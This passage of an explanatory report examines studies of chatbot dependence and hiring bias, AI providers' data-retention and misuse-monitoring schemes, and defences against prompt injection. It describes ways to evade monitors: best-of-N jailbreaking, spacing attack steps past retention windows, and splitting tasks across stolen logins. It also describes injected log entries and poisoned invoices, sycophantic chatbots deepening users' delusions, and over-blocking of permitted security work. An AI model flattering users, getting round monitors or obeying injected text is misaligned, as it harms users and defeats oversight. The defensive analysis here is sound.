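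Simulations can also vary one cause at a time. *AI Psychosis*, a 2026 study of delusional language, had no real AI conversations from the people whose Reddit posts it used, so its researchers built artificial users from those posts and had them talk to three models. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the simulated user is a perfectly logical reasoner who starts 50% sure of a claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Over 10,000 conversations at each setting, a chatbot that more often told the user what they wanted to hear produced more cases of extreme false belief. This shows that flattery can in principle be enough to cause such a spiral, but not how often it does so in real people.

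### What the trials found

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The table gives regression coefficients for the outcomes at the end, after adjustment for starting levels and time spent:

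| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, against free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Longer daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The effects in the first three rows are very small when measured in points on the scales. A change of 0.04 in loneliness is about a twentieth of the starting standard deviation of 0.77 (the typical spread between participants).

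The last row has raised the most concern, since people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so we can't tell from this row, any more than from an ordinary log, whether longer use caused these outcomes. The other rows are adjusted for time spent talking, which also weakens them as evidence. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day and people with text for 4.35, so the conditions themselves changed how long people talked. Comparing only people who talked for equal times is therefore no longer a fully random comparison.

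Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out the season or a holiday as the reason. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that compared people who chatted with an AI companion with people who played word games, 183 in all, every day for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming.

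A larger trial randomised the chatbot's behaviour itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

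After four weeks, people with the warmer versions reported more distress at ending conversations than people with the colder versions, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale, and a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by 5.8 points. The groups did not differ in emotional or social health. Regardless of version, people assigned to emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

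Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who enjoyed the chatbot less over time but found it harder to leave, which is an early sign of dependency but not a diagnosis. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

This trial gives the best evidence that some effects build up over many sessions. A single conversation with a warmer version made no detectable difference to people's wish for companionship a month later. Single-session tests could even mislead, because the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. A company that chose the version people liked best on the first day would choose one that increased attachment without improving wellbeing.

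### How many cases reveal unequal treatment

Equal treatment is a rule about a set of decisions (a hyperproperty), so checking it requires statistics. Suppose a lender's system accepts 50% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. A small sample could easily show a gap of that size by chance, or fail to show a real one.

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

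*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and *z*₂ is 0.8416 if the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the real gap. With rates of 50% and 45%,

*n* = 7.849 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,562.

The auditor therefore needs 1,562 cases per group, or 3,124 in total, and would still miss the gap one time in five. A gap of 10 points takes far fewer cases to find. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 389 per group as enough to tell 50% from 40%.

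The formula assumes that the groups differ only in the characteristic under test. Real applicants also differ in income, debts and credit history, so a 5-point gap in a lender's records might reflect those differences. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but would not show what caused it.

Auditors can avoid this problem by writing matched pairs of applications that are identical except for, say, a name that suggests the applicant's race. Only pairs with different decisions say anything about the gap. If *d* is the share of such pairs and *g* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is

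(1.96√*d* + 0.8416√(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*².

Medical researchers use this formula to compare two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If 10% of pairs get different decisions and the gap is 5 points, the auditor needs about 312 pairs, or 624 applications instead of the 3,124 needed without matching. This reduction depends on the system making consistent decisions. If its output varied so much that half of all pairs got different decisions, the auditor would need about 1,570 pairs, or 3,140 applications, so matching would not reduce the number of applications.

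### What recent audits found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models on 24,024 matched pairs of candidates. They wrote four pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings, giving one candidate in every pair a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

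GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

The other 94% of pairs got the same answer twice, so they added nothing to the difference. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Every later model had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names. The largest of these was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

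Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. They asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. Comparing four groups in three fields and three formats gave 36 planned tests. False alarms add up over many tests, as they do over many exchanges. Even if nothing were wrong and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 84%.

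After correction for this, none of the 36 tests showed a significant gap. In hiring, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher, but the range of error around that figure almost included zero. To find out what their method could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the rankings. They recovered large ones well but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest from no bias, so the tests may have missed small real gaps.

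The two audits are more consistent than their headline findings suggest. Both found small gaps or none in recent models. They also tested one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues measured a gap of about one point in favour of Black-sounding names. Vohra and Ravikiran mainly report averages over five models, which can hide a gap in one of them.

The results also depended on how the auditors asked the question. When all four candidates had the same application and different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But this kind of audit can't measure a preference if there is one. When Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the applications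 and balanced the names across them, the models identified a test only 2% of the time. The advantage of being listed first was then about as large as any effect of race.

In one of their own checks, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 points, but the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. Once the applications matched, the gap was 0.01. A lender that compares its real customers could make the same mistake, and it cannot match them exactly.

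*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a similar design for lending, with 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications under different names. If 10% of pairs got different decisions, 1,500 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of about 2.3 percentage points. However, names are a weak signal of race, and a model that ignores them might still respond to dialect or an address.

### Which tests can stop harm in progress

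| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Can it stop harm in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following one person over time | That this user is getting worse | Whether the AI contributed | Yes |
| Sampling many conversations | How common a pattern is | What happens to each person | No |
| Controlled trial | The average effect of a design | Which users it will harm | Only among participants |
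| Matched-pair audit | Whether a name changes decisions | How the system treats real applicants | No, but it can prevent harm before release |
| Comparing real decisions | The size of a gap in practice | Whether the groups were equally placed | Only after many decisions |

A company that follows one person can act while the harm is still developing, without first proving what caused it. If a user seems to be losing touch with reality, the chatbot should stop agreeing with the delusion whether or not it helped to create it. False alarms will be common. If severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, the rate on Claude.ai, and a monitor caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations, about 6% of its flags would be correct. That many false alarms would be tolerable if a flag led to a more careful reply or a suggestion to take a break, but not if it led to a call to the user's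 family.

Trials are too slow to protect the people already using a product, but they can show what to watch for. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor for dependence should look for growing distress at the end of conversations, and that satisfaction scores would be misleading. Monitoring one person also requires a record of how that person used to behave, because a sad message means something different when the sender was cheerful a month earlier.

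A matched-pair audit before release is the only test of equal treatment in the table that can find a gap before it affects anyone. Comparing real decisions takes much longer. A lender that receives 100 applications a week from the smaller group would need almost 16 weeks to reach 1,562. If the true gap were 5 points, the system would by then have turned down about 78 people in that group whom it would have accepted at the other group's rate. The lender could still reopen those cases if it had kept the applications.

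## Who keeps and reads the records that global rules need?

A monitor can check a global rule only if somebody kept the earlier records, just as a lender can reopen an old case only if it kept the application. A monitor for a local rule needs each exchange only until it has judged it. For example, once a program has found no card number in an answer, the provider can delete the answer and the result remains valid.

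How much a monitor has to keep for a global rule depends on the rule. The daily transfer limit requires one running total per account, which reveals little about anyone. For a split task, nobody knows in advance which details will matter, so the safest course is to keep the full text. Some AI companies offer business customers zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A series of mildly suspicious scores can be a reason to investigate an account, but investigators can't read the discarded conversations or search them for a newly discovered method of attack.

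The customers who want zero data retention often have little choice. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports on patients. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many of them work under rules about who may see such material, and if they add a company that stores their data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts.

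### The dispute of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts to and answers from its Mythos-class models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Nothing changed for people with ordinary Claude subscriptions, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But organisations with zero data retention had to give it up for any work with the new models.

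Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of small variations on one prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 78%. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

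Not all of these examples justify storing records for 30 days. An attacker could send 300 variations in an afternoon, so a day or two of storage would probably be enough to expose them. Anthropic's investigators took ten days to map the 2025 espionage operation, which is a reason to keep records for weeks. A patient attacker can still outlast the limit by spacing the steps of an attack ten days apart, because a 30-day store then never holds more than four of them, unless the monitor flagged an earlier step and kept it for longer.

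The original terms let employees read a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Reviewers had to use tools that prevented copying and export. The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, still limits access to a small group of approved reviewers and records each access in a log that they can't alter. But it mentions flagged content only as an example of when review can happen, drops the word "serious", and leaves out the ban on copying. Anthropic's public terms therefore commit it to less than before, though its practice may not have changed.

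Many customers, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic that they understood the reason for retention but found it hard to use the models on those terms. On August 19, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule, a comparison OpenAI had clearly meant its customers to make. The next day, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, a member of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that the company was working on a system that would keep the data on customers' own infrastructure.

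Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened a public beta in November. Some customers could now keep the records themselves, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default minimum retention period for the whole class, which by November also included Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore only partly right to describe the September announcement as a reversal. Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) had already argued in August that where a mandatory copy is stored is a separate question from whether it exists.

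Anthropic also let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention until the new system was ready, which is awkward for its earlier claim that effective detection requires stored data. The exception mainly covers companies' internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, so the company may have judged that known businesses posed little risk for a few months. If so, retention was more a precaution that Anthropic could relax for customers it trusted than a technical necessity for every customer.

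### Where the records are now

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the text is** | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if the customer buys through their platforms | In the customer's cloud storage; OpenAI is developing encrypted storage of its own | In the customer's cloud storage, if it chooses this |
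| **Who holds the keys** | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| **What reads the text** | Anthropic's safety software, and approved reviewers in some cases | OpenAI's safety software | Safety software run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on services they manage |
| **Who sees an alert** | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only its category and severity | The customer |

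In the last two arrangements, the provider's software still reads the text. OpenAI promises that its personnel can't, and *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, advises buyers to notice that wording.

The two newer systems also differ in how much they store. According to Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, Private Safety Processing saves an exchange only if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the exchange and keeps it in the customer's storage for 30 days, while OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to its location. This keeps most innocent exchanges out of storage, but what the wider check covers then depends largely on a check of single exchanges.

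Suppose that an attacker splits a task into five pieces, that none of them looks suspicious enough for a referral, and that the system samples 10% of the rest at random. The chance that it stores at least two of the five, the minimum for any comparison, is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%.

With 50 pieces, the chance is about 97%. The 10% figure is invented, and OpenAI may set its classifier to refer exchanges on very weak evidence. But sampling, like linking accounts, will generally work better against large operations than small ones.

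Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen an employee's login. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team has to find the underlying conversations in its own storage.

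Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who keep the data pay their cloud provider to store, read, write and move it. OpenAI doesn't mention charges in its announcement, but its records also go into the customer's storage account, so the customer presumably pays those fees too. Text takes up little space, so the fees will probably be lower than the wages of the people who investigate alerts.

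Customers also give up some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a company on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's hosted service. If the company encrypts its data with its own key, it also loses an option that makes the newest models answer in a fixed data format.

The promise of zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, under a heading that applies this "regardless of arrangement". That seems to include Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. A bank would want its contract to specify whether Anthropic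 can keep flagged sessions.

### What can still be linked across customers

When Anthropic holds everyone's records, its software can in principle compare any two accounts. That becomes much harder once each customer's text is stored separately under its own key. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their new systems find patterns across accounts, but neither makes clear in its announcement whether those accounts can belong to different customers.

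Brown and colleagues' monitor groups similar requests from all users, so it could miss attacks if each company's records were monitored separately. In the earlier example, five requests that scored 0.45 each triggered a review because together they passed a threshold of 2. Suppose an attacker has stolen logins from two companies and sends three of the requests through one and two through the other. With a separate monitor for each company, the totals are 1.35 and 0.9, and neither total triggers a review.

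The provider still has some evidence that doesn't depend on the text. It can see who pays for an account and when requests arrive, and OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert. If two companies had the same rare type of alert in the same hour, that would be a good reason to telephone them. But this works only after a monitor has raised an alert, and an attacker splits a task to avoid raising one. Providers could compare embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of text, but embeddings detailed enough to match two requests can also reveal a lot about what the requests said.

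This gap may matter less than it seems, because the networks of fraudulent accounts that copied Claude's outputs would be unlikely to qualify for the kind of arrangements Anthropic negotiates with banks. Their traffic would stay where Anthropic can compare it. The cases most likely to be missed are stolen logins at several companies and products that pass requests from a company's own customers to a model.

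### Ways to read less

Providers can also limit what people read without moving the records. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, reports on how people use Claude without showing analysts individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries by their embeddings. A model then gives each group a title and a description. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, because a rare topic might identify one person.

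To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio's overall picture of usage is right, at least for artificial conversations, but it doesn't measure the share of misuse that Clio would find. A tool could sort almost every conversation correctly and still put a careful attacker's questions under "network administration", because they would seem to belong there.

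Clio helped to find a coordinated network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The network was large enough to form a visible group. Clio hides groups below a minimum size, which protects a person with an unusual illness but also hides an attacker with three accounts. Lowering the minimum would expose both. Before Anthropic can ban anyone, its staff have to trace a group back to its accounts, which removes the privacy of any innocent people in the group.

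In hierarchical summarisation, one model summarises each session of an account's activity and another summarises those summaries, so a reviewer can see what the account is doing overall before opening any session. Anthropic developed the method to monitor models that operate a computer by clicking and typing, where much of the possible misuse depends on quantity. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but thousands from the same account may be fraud. If an account has 200 sessions of 5,000 words and each summary is 100 words long, a reviewer who reads every session summary reads 20,000 words instead of a million.

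Hierarchical summarisation fails when the first summary leaves out something that becomes important later. In Yang and colleagues' example of the appointment date, the programme code and the public directory, a sensible summary of the first session might not mention the date. If each summary keeps a relevant clue 90% of the time, and a case depends on five clues from different sessions, all five survive in about 59% of cases. A reviewer can go back to the full text, but only if somebody has kept it and the summaries gave some reason to look. The method therefore reduces how much people read much more than how much the provider has to store.

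### A condition of release, or surveillance?

Anthropic argues that its most capable models would be more dangerous without monitoring. A provider that can't look for patterns has to judge each request on its own, and must block more legitimate work or let more attacks through. Anthropic already blocks some security testing on Fable 5, even for professionals who have permission. If it could see how a series of requests developed, it could allow more of the ambiguous ones. On this view, customers accept some monitoring in return for a more useful model.

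The objection is that nearly all the stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and the provider can't exempt them because it can't tell in advance whose records will matter. Hackers can also steal stored conversations, and courts can demand them, for purposes unrelated to safety. Moving the records to the customer shifts these risks to the customer but doesn't remove them.

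For an employee, the move could make things worse. Someone who asks an assistant at work about an illness or a quarrel with a manager may be less bothered by a stranger at Anthropic reading the conversation than by a colleague reading it. Under the newer arrangements, the employer holds the records and decides who may open them. Many companies already log what their staff do on work computers, so the change will be small for some employees. But AI companies promise privacy to their customer, who may be the employer rather than the person typing.

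Sending alerts to the customer has an advantage, because the customer often knows the missing fact. A bank can find out in minutes whether its security team ordered a fake phishing campaign, while a reviewer at Anthropic could only guess. Customers also have strong reason to act on a stolen login.

They have less reason to act on other alerts. Suppose a company has 200,000 innocent sessions a month and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Its staff would get 200 false alerts, which would take 100 hours to check at half an hour each. If a thief's sessions produced five more, about one alert in 41 would be real, and a tired team might well miss the real ones. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

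Alerting the customer is useless if the customer is behind the misuse. OpenAI can still act, because it receives the category and severity and can use them to decide on enforcement. But it would have to act without seeing the conversation, and a customer that wanted to appeal might have to hand over the text it had wanted to keep private. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores a Safety Case. The company's classifiers would still check each request as it arrives, so the model wouldn't be unguarded, but they miss attacks that are split well across requests.

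### What an outside auditor could check

Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't yet tell how much safety the monitoring provides. An auditor could check some of the privacy promises without reading any conversations. Access logs show whether anyone opened a record. With remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement of which program it is running, and the auditor can compare that with the program it has inspected. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. For example, each update changes the program, so the auditor would have to inspect it again.

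Attestation proves which program ran, but not how well it finds misuse. To measure that, an auditor could open test accounts and stage attacks. If the monitor caught 80 of 100, its true recall on attacks of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. Splitting each attack between two test customers would also show whether the system links records across customers. The results would apply only to attacks the auditor had thought of, but the tests wouldn't expose anyone's data.

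The false-positive rate is harder to check, because somebody has to read real alerts and decide which were mistaken. Customers could report how many alerts they confirmed and how many they dismissed, without sending any text. The auditor would then depend on their honesty and diligence, and a customer that dismissed every alert unread would make the false-positive rate look much too high. It would be better if some customers let the auditor read a random sample of alerts on their premises, although those customers might not be typical.

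In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. These assessors may be able to examine a monitor far more closely than people without inside access could. But if Private Safety Processing works as described, OpenAI can't read the conversations behind an alert, so it can't show them to the assessors.

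Real attacks that the monitor missed are the hardest thing to audit. To find them, auditors would have to search conversations that nobody flagged, which customers have the most reason to keep private. They would also have to do this within 30 days, because the records are then deleted unless the customer chooses to keep them longer.

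## Can a global rule be replaced by local ones?

A company that could replace its global rules with local ones would have far fewer conversations to store, read and protect. But no exact replacement exists if the monitor checks only one exchange at a time. Suppose a local rule *g* flagged at least one exchange in exactly those sequences that break a global rule *f*. A single exchange is also a sequence, so *g* would flag an exchange exactly when that exchange alone breaks *f*. Then *f* would meet the definition of a local rule, which contradicts the assumption that it is global.

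Designers can get around this by adding information to each exchange, such as a running total, a label or proof of who is asking. Otherwise they have to accept some errors, either by choosing the reply that works best across everyone who might ask or by refusing more requests.

### Carrying a counter forward

The daily transfer limit is the simplest case, because the payment tool can check each transfer against a running total. If every payment goes through the tool, this check enforces the limit exactly. A differential privacy budget is also a running total, and progression carries a similar summary forward for rules about order.

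The limit the company wrote may not be the one it wanted, though. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can move $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this, but the tool must then store the time and amount of each recent transfer.

Most tasks don't come with a limit as clear as $1,000. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which mainly addresses prompt injection, takes some of its limits from past behaviour. In one example, a malicious log entry leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service unavailable.

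Before a task begins, a language model picks out any limits in the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum of three e-mails, and assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of permitted tools and three thresholds, one each for tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outsider, and tokens. Du and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs. Ordinary code then checks every call the agent proposes. It blocks calls that break the user's limits or use a tool outside the list. When a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and multiplies that threshold by 1.5.

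The thresholds therefore slow an agent down without stopping it. If the threshold is 10 calls, an agent that ignores every prompt can still make 100 calls after six interruptions. The thresholds also interrupt some harmless runs. By design, about 5% of these runs exceed each threshold, so three thresholds would interrupt between 5% and 15% of them at least once.

Du and colleagues tested the system on DTap, a set of simulated tasks in 14 fields in which another AI agent devises the attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, with no loss in completed tasks. On three other sets of tests, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The tests used the running totals together with the rules on single calls, so the results don't show how much the totals achieve alone. A plausible reason some attacks on DTap still succeeded is that an attack needing only one or two permitted actions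 never builds up a large total.

A counter also requires the company to specify in advance what to add up. The company can do this for restarts and dollars, but the steps of a fraud have no common unit. And if it keeps a separate total for each account, an attacker can start again from zero by opening a second one.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may receive it. When software combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. Before the agent acts, a program compares the labels on the data with the policy for that action.

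*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example that spans two sessions. On Monday, a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put a different bank account on the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The payment looks normal, but the account number still has a label showing that it came from an outside document. A program can use that label to stop the payment without rereading Monday's session.

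CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this idea with two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
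2. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It can't call tools or change the program.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records the source and permitted readers of every value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy for that tool. The e-mail policy might require that the recipient already has permission to read the document.

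An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never received the notes. The attacker could still replace Bob's address, but the interpreter would then block the e-mail, because the new recipient isn't allowed to read the document.

In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a modest drop in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. But the guarantee does depend on the quality of the policies. Girrens and Wang point out that somebody has to write them for each tool, and that a mistake or omission leaves a gap.

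Their own system, SPA, applies one general rule instead and keeps the labels on results that it stores for later sessions. Attacks succeeded in 0.0% of tests on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. Adding the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original tests and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked ones, a much larger drop than CaMeL's.

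Most of this loss came from the rule that untrusted data must not determine an important action. Legitimate tasks often require breaking that rule. An agent can't pay a genuine invoice without using the account number on it, and the label doesn't show whether the invoice is genuine.

A rule that restricts only where private data may go seems much easier to check. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, a system that labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. The check runs outside the conversation, so no one can bypass it by persuading the agent. Where the meaning of a text matters, a separate language model compares the draft with the protected records.

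Under FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked across eight attacks. FlowSeal scored 72.4% on harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the other defences. One attack asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list that mixes true and false facts about somebody. The remaining entries reveal which facts are true, although the agent has written nothing. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the items under an existing defence and none under FlowSeal.

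The results suggest that preventing leaks of secrets interferes less with useful work than keeping untrusted data out does. They don't show that FlowSeal is the better design, because Shim and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, SPA's main target, and the two teams used different tasks.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, compares nine kinds of protection. It concludes that only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage, in which several permitted answers combine to reveal a secret, and leakage by inference across sessions. The survey recommends information-flow control to any developer who can adopt only one advanced mechanism, but rates it "emerging" because it is still under active research. This conclusion is based on a mapping of the literature, which doesn't measure how much leakage each mechanism would prevent.

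The coverage also depends on somebody choosing suitable labels. Take the appointment date and the programme code that together reveal a user's counselling. Suppose the date may go to the user and an employer, and the code to the user and an insurer. A sentence that combines them may then go only to the user:

{user, employer} ∩ {user, insurer} = {user}.

But if each record looked harmless enough for the label "anyone", the combination gets that label as well, and the secret can leave.

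Labels also don't follow a fact once a person has read it, so they can't stop that person from combining two answers. They offer little protection against task splitting in cyberattacks either, because a request for a network-scanning script may contain no protected data.

### Permission at the step that matters

A company can also let most of a run proceed and require permission only for the action that would do the damage. "Do not help anyone defraud our staff" might then become "send no e-mail to more than 50 employees unless the head of security approves it". The approver may know something that isn't in any log, for example that the company is holding a training exercise that week.

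This guarantees that the e-mail won't go out without approval, if the agent has no other way to send it. The approver can still make a bad decision. Someone who sees only a single $400 transfer will approve it for the same reason a monitor would, so the request should also show the day's total.

Frequent requests also wear people down. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the approver will see a harmful one about every 50 days, and may well have stopped reading the requests by then. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) encourages security customers to use an automatic review mode, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent carries them out. This saves the user's time, but an automatic reviewer may not know about the training exercise.

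Asking the user for approval offers no protection when the user is the attacker, so for sensitive subjects a provider can check who the user is instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to attack it. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a trusted-access programme that gave security professionals fewer restrictions once they had proved their identity. By April, the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

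Individual applicants have to pass a government ID check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Since September 1, 2026, they have also had to sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone.

In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. It measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login:

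| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the external safeguards | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the external safeguards made almost no difference here, because the general model itself refuses nearly all of these requests. The large change came from using a second model, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only to approved users. Security professionals who can't or won't prove their identity have to use the setup in the first row.

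Verifying someone's identity doesn't show what they intend to do. An employee of a respectable security firm could still attack a former employer, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse. OpenAI therefore still monitors verified users. In April it warned that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention and on use through other companies' platforms, where it can see less of what users do.

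### Answering as though to everyone who might ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. Claude typically can't verify who is asking, and it will give them all similar answers, so its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

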